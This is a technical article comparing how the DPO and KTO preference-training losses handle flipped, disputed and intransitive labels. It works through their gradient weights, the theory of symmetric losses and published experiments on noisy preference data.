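# Robustness of Binary and Pairwise Preference Losses to Noisy and Intransitive Labels

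## The two losses and the ways a label can be wrong

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training, usually one of the last, in which developers adjust the model to fit judgements about its responses. People or other AI models make these judgements, either by picking the better of two responses to the same prompt or by marking a single response as good or bad, as users do with a thumbs-up button. A loss function assigns each labelled example a number, which is low when the model already agrees with the label, and training changes the model to reduce the average of these numbers.

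*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a widely used loss for comparisons. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which trains on responses marked good or bad.

Annotators make mistakes, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button, and even careful annotators can disagree. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a 10% increase in the rate of reversed labels can lower alignment performance by 30%. Practitioners therefore choose a loss partly for its reputed tolerance of bad labels. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), standard DPO treats every label as correct and can overfit to the wrong ones. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) describes KTO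 as the suitable method "when undesirable responses are noisy, sparse, or incompletely paired". KTO's reputation goes back to its creators, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who argue that it in effect ignores noisy examples. Does KTO tolerate bad labels better than DPO, and if so, is that because of the good/bad format of its data or the shape of its loss curve?

### One judgement in two formats

Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives seven minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one, and recommends cooling the egg in cold water. Response B reads "About ten minutes." An annotator prefers A. A dataset can record this judgement in one of two formats.

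| Format | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| One preference pair | The prompt, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one |
| Two binary labels | The prompt with A: desirable |
| | The prompt with B: undesirable |

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, whereas a binary label applies to a single response, and the labeler doesn't need to have seen any others.

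### The DPO loss

Both losses measure the trained model against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model. The implicit reward of a response is the log of their ratio:

r(x, y) = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

It is zero when training begins, positive for responses that training has made likelier and negative for those it has made less likely. (Rafailov and colleagues multiply this quantity by a constant β before they call it a reward. Keeping β separate makes the two losses easier to compare.)

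DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. In that model each response has a reward R, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons. It then trains the language model to earn high reward, minus a penalty of β times its distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known property of this procedure: the best possible model for a reward R satisfies R(x, y) = β r(x, y) + β log Z(x). The term Z(x) is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin

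m = β r(x, y_chosen) − β r(x, y_rejected)

and the Bradley-Terry chance of the observed choice becomes σ(m). The DPO loss is the negative log of that chance, averaged (E) over the dataset:

L_DPO = −E [ log σ(m) ]

No separate reward model remains. The cancellation also explains why DPO needs pairs, since a single response leaves Z(x) in place.

The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point, and a lower value lets it move further. A typical value is 0.1. At that setting, if training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of B, the implicit rewards are 0.069 and −0.069, the margin is 0.14, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626.

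### The KTO loss

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, they respond less and less to each further step away from it, and losses usually weigh more than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept this general form but replaced the theory's power function, which is awkward to optimize, with the logistic function. For each labelled response the loss is

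λ_D [ 1 − σ( β( r(x, y) − z0 ) ) ] if the label is desirable

λ_U [ 1 − σ( β( z0 − r(x, y) ) ) ] if the label is undesirable

and L_KTO is the average over all labelled responses. The symbols β and r mean what they mean in DPO. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. Both equal 1 by default, and any setting with λ_D = λ_U bears the name loss-neutral. Unequal weights help when one kind of label is scarce. On imbalanced samples from three public datasets, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the best results when the weighted ratio of desirable to undesirable examples was 4:3, whichever kind was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, 1:1 worked best.

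The remaining symbol, z0, is the reference point. It replaces the rejected response as the thing against which the loss measures a reward. In principle z0 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of responses that the trained model itself would write. Computing it properly would mean sampling new responses throughout training. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take the examples in the current batch, match each prompt with a response that belongs to a different prompt, and average the implicit rewards of these mismatched combinations:

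z0 = max( 0, average of r(x, y′) over mismatched prompts x and responses y′ )

The egg prompt might be paired with a paragraph about tax forms. The average can be negative, which a true divergence cannot be, so they set a floor at zero. They also treat z0 as a constant when computing the update, so training does not directly optimize it.

The z0 term discounts generic change. If the model has only become more willing to produce a certain kind of text, whatever the prompt, r and z0 rise together and the loss on a desirable example hardly changes. In the egg example, with both weights at 1, the loss on each response is 0.483 when z0 is 0. When z0 is 0.5, the loss on A rises to 0.495, because part of A's gain now counts as generic change, and the loss on B falls to 0.470.

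DPO uses paired data and a logarithmic loss, while KTO uses unpaired data and a bounded loss, so comparing them cannot by itself show which difference matters. DPO's loss is unbounded, and when the model firmly ranks a pair the wrong way, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of the margin. KTO's σ lies between 0 and 1, so the loss on any example is at most its weight λ. The shape of the loss does not depend on the form of the data, since a bounded loss can also be applied to paired margins and a logarithmic loss to single labels.

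The shape of the curve also determines whether a loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for a label and for the reversed label always sum to the same constant. Loss-neutral KTO is symmetric for any fixed z0, because the two values sum to λ whatever the reward. DPO is not symmetric, because the sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 5.01 at a margin of 5.

### Four different problems

"Noisy preference data" can mean several things, and a loss that copes with one may do badly on another.

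In the simplest case, uniform flips, every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, whatever the prompt and responses. For example, a fault in the annotation software might swap one label in ten. It is as likely to affect the egg pair as a pair in which one response recommends microwaving the egg in its shell. If the true chance of preferring the chosen response is p, the chance of seeing that label in the data is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.1, a clear preference of 95% falls to 86%, and a weak one of 55% falls to 54%. Much of the work on robust training assumes uniform flips because a single number describes them.

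Xu and colleagues object that annotators' mistakes depend on what they are reading. In their model of instance-dependent noise, each example has its own flip probability, given by a logistic function of three features of the pair: response length, perplexity (how improbable the text is to the model) and implicit rewards. Long responses strain the annotator's attention and high-perplexity text is often hard to follow, so both may raise the error rate.

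Labeling errors are usually thought to be most common when two options are close. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses this idea in a simulation where each label records which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. The more alike the two strengths are, the more often the simulation reverses the label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that people also mislabel easy comparisons, through a careless click or a swapped pair. These errors are easier to correct because the wrong label looks odd. A reversed label on a close comparison is hard to spot because the Bradley-Terry model expects nearly even votes there, and according to the same paper, no method can correct it.

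Given that expectation, a label that favours the response with the lower reward is not necessarily an error. Under Bradley-Terry, 45% of sincere labels on a 55/45 pair do so. Xu and colleagues separate sincere disagreement from corruption by modelling annotation in two stages. The annotator first makes a judgement that follows the Bradley-Terry model, and distraction or tampering may then corrupt the label. In real data only the final label is visible.

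Annotator disagreement involves no corruption. One person wants the detail in response A, another asked a short question and likes the short answer in B, and both labels correctly report what those people think. Disagreement is hard to tell apart from noise, however. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that would produce an even split of labels. All the annotators might be undecided and answer at random, half might firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody might have a preference but the form made them choose. The paper proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average leaning, so no test on such labels can separate these situations more reliably than a coin toss.

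Extra data can distinguish a firm split among annotators from random answering. If the same annotators judge a pair twice, those who are firmly split disagree with each other half the time but never with themselves, while those who answer at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict others. Letting annotators abstain also reveals hidden ties. The distinction matters for training because correcting for random flips makes sense when the answers are random, but erases a real minority preference when the split is firm. Most experiments that flip labels on purpose would imitate only random error.

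The last problem needs a third response, C, which explains that the time depends on the egg's size and the altitude. Suppose a third of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and the group's preferences are intransitive even though every annotator is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use this pattern to show that no method that gives each response a single reward can match all three majorities, because A's reward would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's. The Bradley-Terry model is one such method. They also prove that, barring exact ties, some reward function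 agrees with all the majorities whenever there is no cycle.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use "intransitivity" differently. Their theorem on it concerns people who contradict each other over one pair, some preferring A to B and others B to A, which this section calls annotator disagreement. A cycle needs at least three responses, so a dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain one. A 60/40 split over one pair fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a reward gap of about 0.41, but no set of rewards fits the cycle.

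### Turning pairs into binary labels

The standard academic datasets contain preference pairs, so anyone training with KTO on them has to split the pairs first. Ethayarajh and colleagues marked every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which turns n pairs into 2n examples. They call the assumption behind this naive, but the KTO trainer in Hugging Face's widely used TRL library now splits paired data automatically, according to the *TRL documentation*. Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* page gives an example with two prompts, "The sky is" and "The sun is". The chosen endings are "blue" and "in the sky", and the rejected ones are "green" and "in the sea", which become four labelled rows.

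Those four labels are fine because the rejected endings are false. But in the egg pair, response B is short and correct. An annotator who prefers A has not called B bad, yet splitting the pair labels B undesirable.

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which two responses, A and B, score 9 and 8 out of 10. A model trained to the optimum on that one pair with a pairwise loss such as DPO always produces A and never B. A pairwise loss can therefore suppress a good response even when the label, "A is better than B", is true. Splitting the pair for a binary loss also makes the label false, because it marks B as undesirable.

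The opposite error happens when both responses are poor. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a response that scores 1 beats one that scores 0, and splitting that pair would label the winner desirable. Annotation rules can limit this error. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-annotated dataset, annotators may answer that neither response is valid, but only for egregious failures. If both responses merely could be better, annotators must still pick a winner.

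After splitting, label errors are also no longer independent, because one flipped pair becomes two wrong binary labels on the same prompt. A response that beats one response and loses to another gets both labels. In the three-way cycle above, each response wins half of its comparisons, so it gets equal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels, and the labels no longer show which response beat which.

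If a dataset has numerical scores, there are better ways to assign labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, among other options, labeling every response above a fixed threshold desirable, which would give the 9 and the 8 the same label. They also suggest using the average score for each prompt as the cutoff, but with only these two responses, the 8 would again be labeled undesirable. Labels that people gave directly to single responses avoid conversion errors, though they can still contain ordinary mistakes. When an experiment trains DPO and KTO on the same pairs, however, KTO receives some wrong labels even before any are deliberately flipped.

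For preference data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO when noise and intransitivity are low, because KTO may then learn too little from the data. When both are high, they recommend KTO because of its better worst-case guarantees.

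## How each loss treats an example that contradicts the model

The claim that KTO in effect ignores noisy examples rests on a result about gradients. An example whose gradient is near zero barely changes the model's parameters in a training step. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.1 that a response's contribution to the KTO gradient tends to zero as r − z0, its implicit reward relative to the reference point, goes to plus or minus infinity. They then argue that if a response is labeled desirable but the model gives it a very negative reward, the label may be wrong, and KTO avoids fitting it.

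### The gradient weights

The slope of the logistic function at t is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). Differentiating DPO's loss, −log σ(m), with respect to the margin therefore gives −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the trained model's log-probabilities, and the gradient for one pair is

−β σ(−m) × [ ∇log π(y_chosen|x) − ∇log π(y_rejected|x) ]

For KTO, write s = β(r − z0). The losses on desirable and undesirable responses are logistic curves in s, with equal and opposite slopes apart from the λ weights, and z0 counts as a constant, so the gradient for one response is

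∓ β λ σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) × ∇log π(y|x)

with a minus sign for desirable responses and a plus sign for undesirable ones. The ∇ terms give the direction of the change. Leaving out the common factors β and λ, what remains is a weight that depends on how well the model already agrees with the label.

| Loss | Weight | At −4 | At 0 | At +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, by margin m | σ(−m) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
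| KTO, by s | σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The model strongly contradicts the label at −4 for a DPO pair or a KTO response labelled desirable, and at +4 for a KTO response labelled undesirable. KTO gives a desirable response at −4 the same weight as an undesirable response at +4.

The learning rate can rescale a whole row, so the comparisons within each row matter most. Under DPO, a pair that the model firmly ranks the wrong way has about 55 times the weight of a pair that it firmly ranks the right way. Under KTO, the two extremes have equal weight, and an example at the reference point has 14 times that weight. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ROPO* that DPO's weighting can amplify errors, because once a model has learned the right ranking, a flipped label gets a large weight.

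Proposition 4.1 assumes that the gradient of log π(y|x) stays bounded. This condition is fairly mild, because the weight shrinks roughly as e^−|s| and the gradient would have to grow exponentially to cancel it.

The difference between the two rows comes from the shape of the loss, so unpaired data alone does not protect against implausible labels. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced BCO, which uses the same good/bad labels as KTO but a logarithmic loss, −log σ(βr − δ) for a desirable response, where δ is a baseline computed from average rewards. Its weight is σ(δ − βr), which has the same curve as DPO's and equals 0.98 when βr − δ is −4. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) presents both the KTO and BCO losses and cites as an advantage of BCO that it "preserves informative gradients across samples". Conversely, a bounded loss on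 pairs, 1 − σ(m), would have KTO's curve.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) formally tests the same property. It calculates how far a small share of flipped pairs would shift a model trained to the optimum on clean data. A loss passes the test, and is called "redescending", if the influence of a flipped pair fades to zero as the model's disagreement with it grows. DPO fails because the influence levels off at a constant above zero. Four variants of DPO also fail, including three designed for noisy labels. The paper's own loss, Hölder-DPO, passes because the influence of a flipped pair is DPO's weight multiplied by σ(m)^γ, where γ is a positive setting. The paper does not include KTO, but with γ = 1 that product is σ(m)σ(−m), the same curve as KTO's.

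The test assumes a model that has already learned from clean data. In practice the wrong labels are there from the first step.

### One wrong label during training

Suppose a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a response that recommends microwaving an egg in its shell. At the first training step the model is identical to the reference model, so r, z0 and s are all 0. The wrong label and every correct label in the dataset therefore have the same weight, 0.25, which is the highest possible, and the first update makes the bad advice more likely.

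If many correct labels on similar responses make this kind of advice less likely, the implicit reward of the mislabelled response also falls. The table shows this fall at β = 0.1, alongside a flipped DPO pair whose margin takes the same values as s.

| r − z0 | s | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −10 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| −20 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| −40 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

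At a log-ratio of −10, the model has made the response about 22,000 times less likely, and KTO still applies four fifths of its maximum weight. Long responses reach −40 more easily because log-probabilities add up over tokens (words or pieces of words). To reach it, the probability of each token has to fall by an average of about a third in a 100-token response, compared with 86% in a 20-token response.

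If the dataset has no other examples about eggs or microwaves, little pushes the reward down. The wrong label then keeps most of its weight until the model has learned it. After that, the weight falls at the other end of the curve because the reward now matches the label.

The main gap in this argument is that the weight depends on the model's current probabilities, which may be wrong. The flat part of KTO's curve therefore preserves the model's mistakes along with everything else it has learned so far. If a group of annotators consistently approves of the microwave advice and s for such responses reaches +4, KTO gives a later, correct thumbs-down a weight of 0.02. Under DPO, a correct pair that contradicts the model to the same degree gets 0.98.

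Fujisawa and colleagues tested how often a model's disagreement with a label reveals an error in an easy case. They had GPT2-large, a small older model, continue film reviews, and kept only pairs in which a sentiment classifier scored one continuation clearly higher. They then flipped 40% of the training labels, trained with Hölder-DPO, and flagged the pairs whose labels the trained model found least probable. With γ = 2, their default, 93% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels, although judging by the number flagged, the method caught only a little over half of all the flips. With γ = 1, the setting closest to KTO's curve, 64% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels, compared with the 40% expected from random flagging.

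Flipped labels are much harder to distinguish from correct ones when the comparison is close. Liang and colleagues consider pairs in which 60% of people would prefer the chosen response, in a dataset with 30% uniform flips. Even a model that fits this dataset perfectly under DPO gives the correct label a probability of only 54%. To guarantee a lower loss on a correct label than on a flipped one, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of that optimum, which is a demanding requirement halfway through training. KTO's curve would hardly help here, because it discounts labels that the model confidently contradicts, and the model seldom confidently contradicts flipped labels on close pairs. At a probability of 54%, KTO's weight is 0.248, so correct and flipped labels both keep almost the full 0.25.

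### Hard examples and mislabelled examples

A correct label can also contradict the model when the example is difficult. Discounting examples that contradict the model makes sense if most of them are mislabeled, or if training on them does harm for some other reason.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of each preference pair by splitting a dataset in half, training with DPO on one half and computing the loss on each pair in the other, then averaging the results over three repetitions. Different models trained on different subsets learned to rank the same 300 test pairs correctly in much the same order, so the difficulty ranking reflects more than chance. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the hard examples from UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

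They then tested whether the hard pairs were mislabelled. Using Mistral-7B and a curated dataset of about 7,000 pairs, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40%, and performance dropped as before. This rules out the idea that most of those labels were wrong. It does not rule out a sizeable minority, because if a quarter of the labels were wrong, flipping all of them would create three errors for each one it fixed. A more selective test on UltraFeedback points the same way, however. Flipping only the labels that a separate reward model judged to be wrong raised DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. Training on just the easiest half of the data raised the scores to 27.1% and 24.9%. (These are win rates adjusted for response length.)

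Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, while those with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. Model size doesn't change whether a label is correct, so at least some of the pairs that hurt the smaller model must have been correctly labelled but too difficult for it. Gao and colleagues conclude that hard examples exceed a model's capacity and are not necessarily errors. Errors probably still contribute, since hard pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling mistakes, than on the curated set.

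In the same AlpacaEval 2 comparison, KTO scored 13.1% and 14.2%, below plain DPO, even though its low weights on hard examples might help with correctly labeled data if hard pairs do harm whatever the cause. A likely reason is that KTO starts with every example at full weight, whereas Gao and colleagues removed hard pairs before training, using models that had never seen them. KTO also splits each pair into two separate examples, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the weights.

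*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training pairs but multiplies DPO's loss by σ(m)^γ, which reduces the weight on badly misranked pairs. It builds on a finding by Angelica Chen and colleagues that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the model misranks before training, even though DPO's loss gives them large weights. On AlpacaEval 2, FocalPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-Instruct from 48.2% to 54.7%, and that of Mistral-7B from 20.6% to 22.5%. A version that put extra weight on misranked pairs did worse than DPO.

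This is the most direct evidence that a loss can gain from discounting examples that contradict the model, but the change to the loss was small. At the γ of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used, the weight at a margin of −4 works out to about 0.64, compared with 0.98 for DPO and 0.02 for KTO. The experiment therefore supports a mild discount but does not show whether one as steep as KTO's would help. They also did not flip any labels, so the gain may have come from discounting hard pairs, wrong labels or both.

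There is also evidence that discarded pairs contain useful information. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, define a difficult pair as one whose two responses received similar ratings. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels in UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. The model performed worse when trained on pairs with smaller rating gaps. One suspected cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair when they are very similar.

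Pang and colleagues then trained with DPO on only the easy pairs, followed by supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 hardest, which raises the probability of the chosen response. This worked better than discarding the hard pairs. The result shows that the chosen responses are worth learning from, but it is little evidence of whether the labels are correct. When two responses are about equally good, imitating either one should help, even if the annotator picked the wrong one.

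These studies use "hard" in different senses, and KTO may treat each kind of hard example differently. A pair with similar ratings need not produce extreme rewards, so KTO may keep both responses near full weight. The examples KTO drops are more like those of Gao and colleagues, where a trained model's confident prediction contradicts the label. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected pairs of this kind in Anthropic's HH dataset of human comparisons. Many involved harmful requests that a model should refuse, but both responses gave the information. Neither order is clearly right for such a pair. Removing the flagged pairs improved every method tested, including plain DPO.

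### Underfitting, β and the learning rate

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may ignore data that are hard to learn but necessary for recovering the true reward, and so underfit when the preferences are complex. They suggest a lower β and more epochs (passes through the data).

Lowering β works because s is β times r − z0. The weight falls to about 0.02 when s reaches 4 in either direction, which requires r − z0 to reach 8 at β = 0.5, 40 at β = 0.1 and 400 at β = 0.01. With a low β, hard examples stay near the middle of the curve and continue to affect the model. (The gradient also has a factor of β in front, but optimizers such as AdamW, which the KTO authors recommend, rescale their updates and largely cancel it.)

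Mislabelled examples stay near the middle too, so the remedy for underfitting removes much of the protection against noise. No value of β can separate a hard example from a mislabelled one if both have the same reward. Training for more epochs involves a similar trade-off. An example stuck at s = −4 would need about 14 passes to match the weight of a single pass at s = 0, so extra passes increase the total influence of both hard examples and wrong labels.

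At low β, KTO can fail to protect against good responses wrongly labeled undesirable. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a response's implicit reward cannot exceed −log π_ref(y|x). Suppose the reference model gives a good 100-token response an average probability of one half per token. Its reward cannot exceed 69, so with β = 0.01 and z0 = 0, s cannot exceed 0.69, where the weight is still 0.22. Improving the model will therefore never bring the mislabeled example's weight close to zero. Bad responses wrongly labeled desirable don't have this limit, because their probability can fall almost indefinitely.

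The learning rate determines how far rewards move in a given number of steps. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO's rewards tend to be much smaller than DPO's, and that its best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times higher. For models of about 8 billion parameters, they recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with a DPO default of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Someone who switches from DPO to KTO without changing the learning rate may therefore finish training with most examples still near s = 0, where KTO discounts almost nothing. They also note that the average reward of desirable responses may stay flat if the reference model has already been fine-tuned. Good responses mislabeled as undesirable would then also keep most of their weight.

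There seem to be no published measurements of s or the resulting weights during KTO training. It is therefore unknown how many examples reach the flat region in a typical run, or what share of those are mislabelled.

The closest available evidence is a comparison of three β values. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback for one epoch at each value and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

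| β | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
| 0.10 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 0.50 | 45.0 | 51.8 |

The mathematics score may have fallen at β = 0.5 because of underfitting, or because a high β flattens the loss sooner on examples the model already gets right, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Benchmark scores cannot show which effect was responsible.

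## Random label flips in theory: binary labels or loss shape?

KTO gives less weight to a wrong label only after the model has learned enough to contradict it. Its default loss is also symmetric, which protects against uniform flips from the first training step. Classification researchers worked out what this symmetry guarantees long before KTO existed.

### Symmetric losses in classification

A binary classifier gives each item a score v, and the sign of the score is its guess at the label y, which is either +1 or −1. A loss ℓ is symmetric if, for every score v and some constant C,

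ℓ(+1, v) + ℓ(−1, v) = C

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, credit this condition to a 2013 paper by Manwani and Sastry. (The "symmetric label noise" of the title means uniform flips. It describes the data, whereas a symmetric loss is part of the training method.)

With a flip rate of ε, the expected loss on an example is

(1 − ε) ℓ(y, v) + ε ℓ(−y, v) = (1 − ε) ℓ(y, v) + ε [ C − ℓ(y, v) ] = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(y, v) + εC

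The term εC is the same for every model, and 1 − 2ε is positive as long as fewer than half the labels flip. So a model with a lower average loss than another on clean labels also has a lower average loss on noisy ones, whether or not ε is known. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that only losses meeting the condition rank all models the same way at every flip rate on every dataset. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the guarantee to classifiers with more than two categories.

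Most standard losses are not symmetric. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) points out that the hinge and exponential losses fail the condition, and the logistic loss behind DPO fails it too. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a dataset, constructed by Long and Servedio in 2010, that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. If each label is flipped with the same nonzero probability, however small, a linear classifier trained on the data with the logistic loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, does no better than guessing.

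A symmetric loss need not be bounded. Van Rooyen and colleagues propose the "unhinged" loss, 1 − yv, which is linear and has no lower bound. It is the only convex symmetric loss, apart from rescaled and shifted versions. A symmetric loss can also perform poorly. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's logistic curve with a straight line, which makes it an unhinged loss, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

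### The same property with and without pairs

With s = β(r − z0), as before, KTO's loss is λ_D[1 − σ(s)] on a desirable response and λ_U σ(s) on an undesirable one, and the two add up to λ in the loss-neutral setting. Reversing a label therefore reverses the example's gradient without changing its size. If g is the gradient with the correct label, the expected gradient with flips is

(1 − ε) g + ε (−g) = (1 − 2ε) g

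Randomly flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the average gradient to 60% of its original size, and flipping 40% shrinks it to 20%, but its direction does not change. This follows from the gradient formula in Ethayarajh and colleagues' paper, though they do not make the argument themselves.

The argument holds only if z0 is the same with clean and noisy labels. For a given model and batch, z0 is the same because KTO's estimate of it does not use the labels.

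This result does not depend on unpaired data. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes DPO's margin m to −m. The bounded pairwise loss 1 − σ(m) is symmetric because [1 − σ(m)] + [1 − σ(−m)] = 1, so uniform flips also multiply its expected gradient by 1 − 2ε. BCO trains on binary labels, but its logarithmic loss is not symmetric.

| Loss | Data | Curve | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Logarithmic | No |
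| Pairwise sigmoid | Pairs | Sigmoid | Yes |
| BCO | Binary labels | Logarithmic | No |
| KTO, λ_D = λ_U | Binary labels | Sigmoid | Yes |
| KTO, λ_D ≠ λ_U | Binary labels | Sigmoid | No |

Flips subtract the same amount from every pair's average weight in DPO's gradient, whereas under a symmetric loss they remove the same proportion. If every label is correct before the flips, DPO gives a pair the weight σ(−m). With flips, the average weight becomes (1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m), which simplifies to σ(−m) − ε. The table compares the two losses at a flip rate of 20% (an original calculation).

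| Margin m | DPO, clean | DPO, 20% flips | Pairwise sigmoid, clean | Pairwise sigmoid, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Random flips change the relative weights DPO gives to different pairs. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 1 loses three quarters of its weight, while one that it ranks wrongly by a margin of 2 loses less than a quarter. Beyond a margin of 1.39, the average weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. Because all pairs share the model's parameters, changing their relative weights changes the overall direction of the update.

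At a margin of 0, though, both losses keep exactly 60% of their weight. Every margin is 0 at the first training step, so flips don't change the direction of DPO's first expected update either. Similarly, van Rooyen and colleagues show that strong regularization makes most standard losses behave like the unhinged loss, because it keeps scores small and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. DPO should therefore share much of KTO's tolerance of uniform flips in a short or cautious training run, but lose it as the margins grow.

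### What DPO learns from flipped pairs

If DPO had unlimited data, how much damage would uniform flips do? Liang and colleagues answer this in their Theorem 3.2. If P is the true probability that people prefer one response to another, the model that minimizes DPO's loss on the noisy data gives that preference a probability of

P + (1 − 2P) ε

If the true preference probability is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, the observed probability is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.74. A flip rate ε below one half moves every preference towards 0.5 but never past it. DPO therefore learns the correct order of the two responses but underestimates the strength of the preference.

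The loss of strength is larger than it may look. DPO's optimal margin is the log of the odds, which falls from 2.20 at a probability of 0.9 to 1.05 at 0.74. With β = 0.1, the optimum for clean data multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one by 3.5 billion, compared with about 35,000 for data with 20% flips. Real training runs stop far short of either figure. If the reference model favoured the rejected response by a million to one, the optimum for the flipped data would still rank the two rewards correctly, but the model would still produce the rejected response more often.

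The order also survives more generally. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that every classification-calibrated loss tolerates uniform flips if the model can represent any function. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimizing it always picks the more probable label, and the logistic loss is one example. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) similarly shows that deep neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as noisy data accumulate, without any correction for the noise.

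So in the ideal case, a symmetric loss has no advantage over DPO in ranking responses. Its guarantee matters when the model cannot fit every pair separately. Long and Servedio's classifier fails because it is linear. A language model is far more flexible, but it does not fit every pair separately either, because fine-tuning is short and all prompts share the same parameters. Only experiments can show how close real fine-tuning comes to the ideal case.

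### SymPO: order without strength

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce SymPO, which computes the same margin as DPO for each preference pair but puts it through a symmetric loss, such as the pairwise sigmoid or a "ramp" (a straight slope with flat ends). They prove that training on noisy pairs with such a loss produces a model whose responses have a higher average true reward than the reference model's.

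The key step in the proof shows that training raises the average true reward if the learned rewards rank all responses in the same order as the true rewards, even if the learned rewards are the wrong size. Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by some factor. When the rankings match, better responses get larger factors, so probability moves from worse responses to better ones.

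Nishimori and colleagues show that any classification-calibrated loss, including DPO's, recovers the right order of responses under three assumptions: the data are unlimited, every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing, and the majority always prefers the response with the higher true reward. Uniform flips below 50% never change which response gets the majority of labels, so the theorem also covers DPO trained on flipped pairs. It therefore cannot explain why SymPO beat DPO in their experiments with flipped labels. The explanation must lie in limited data, limited training or shared parameters, which the theorem leaves out.

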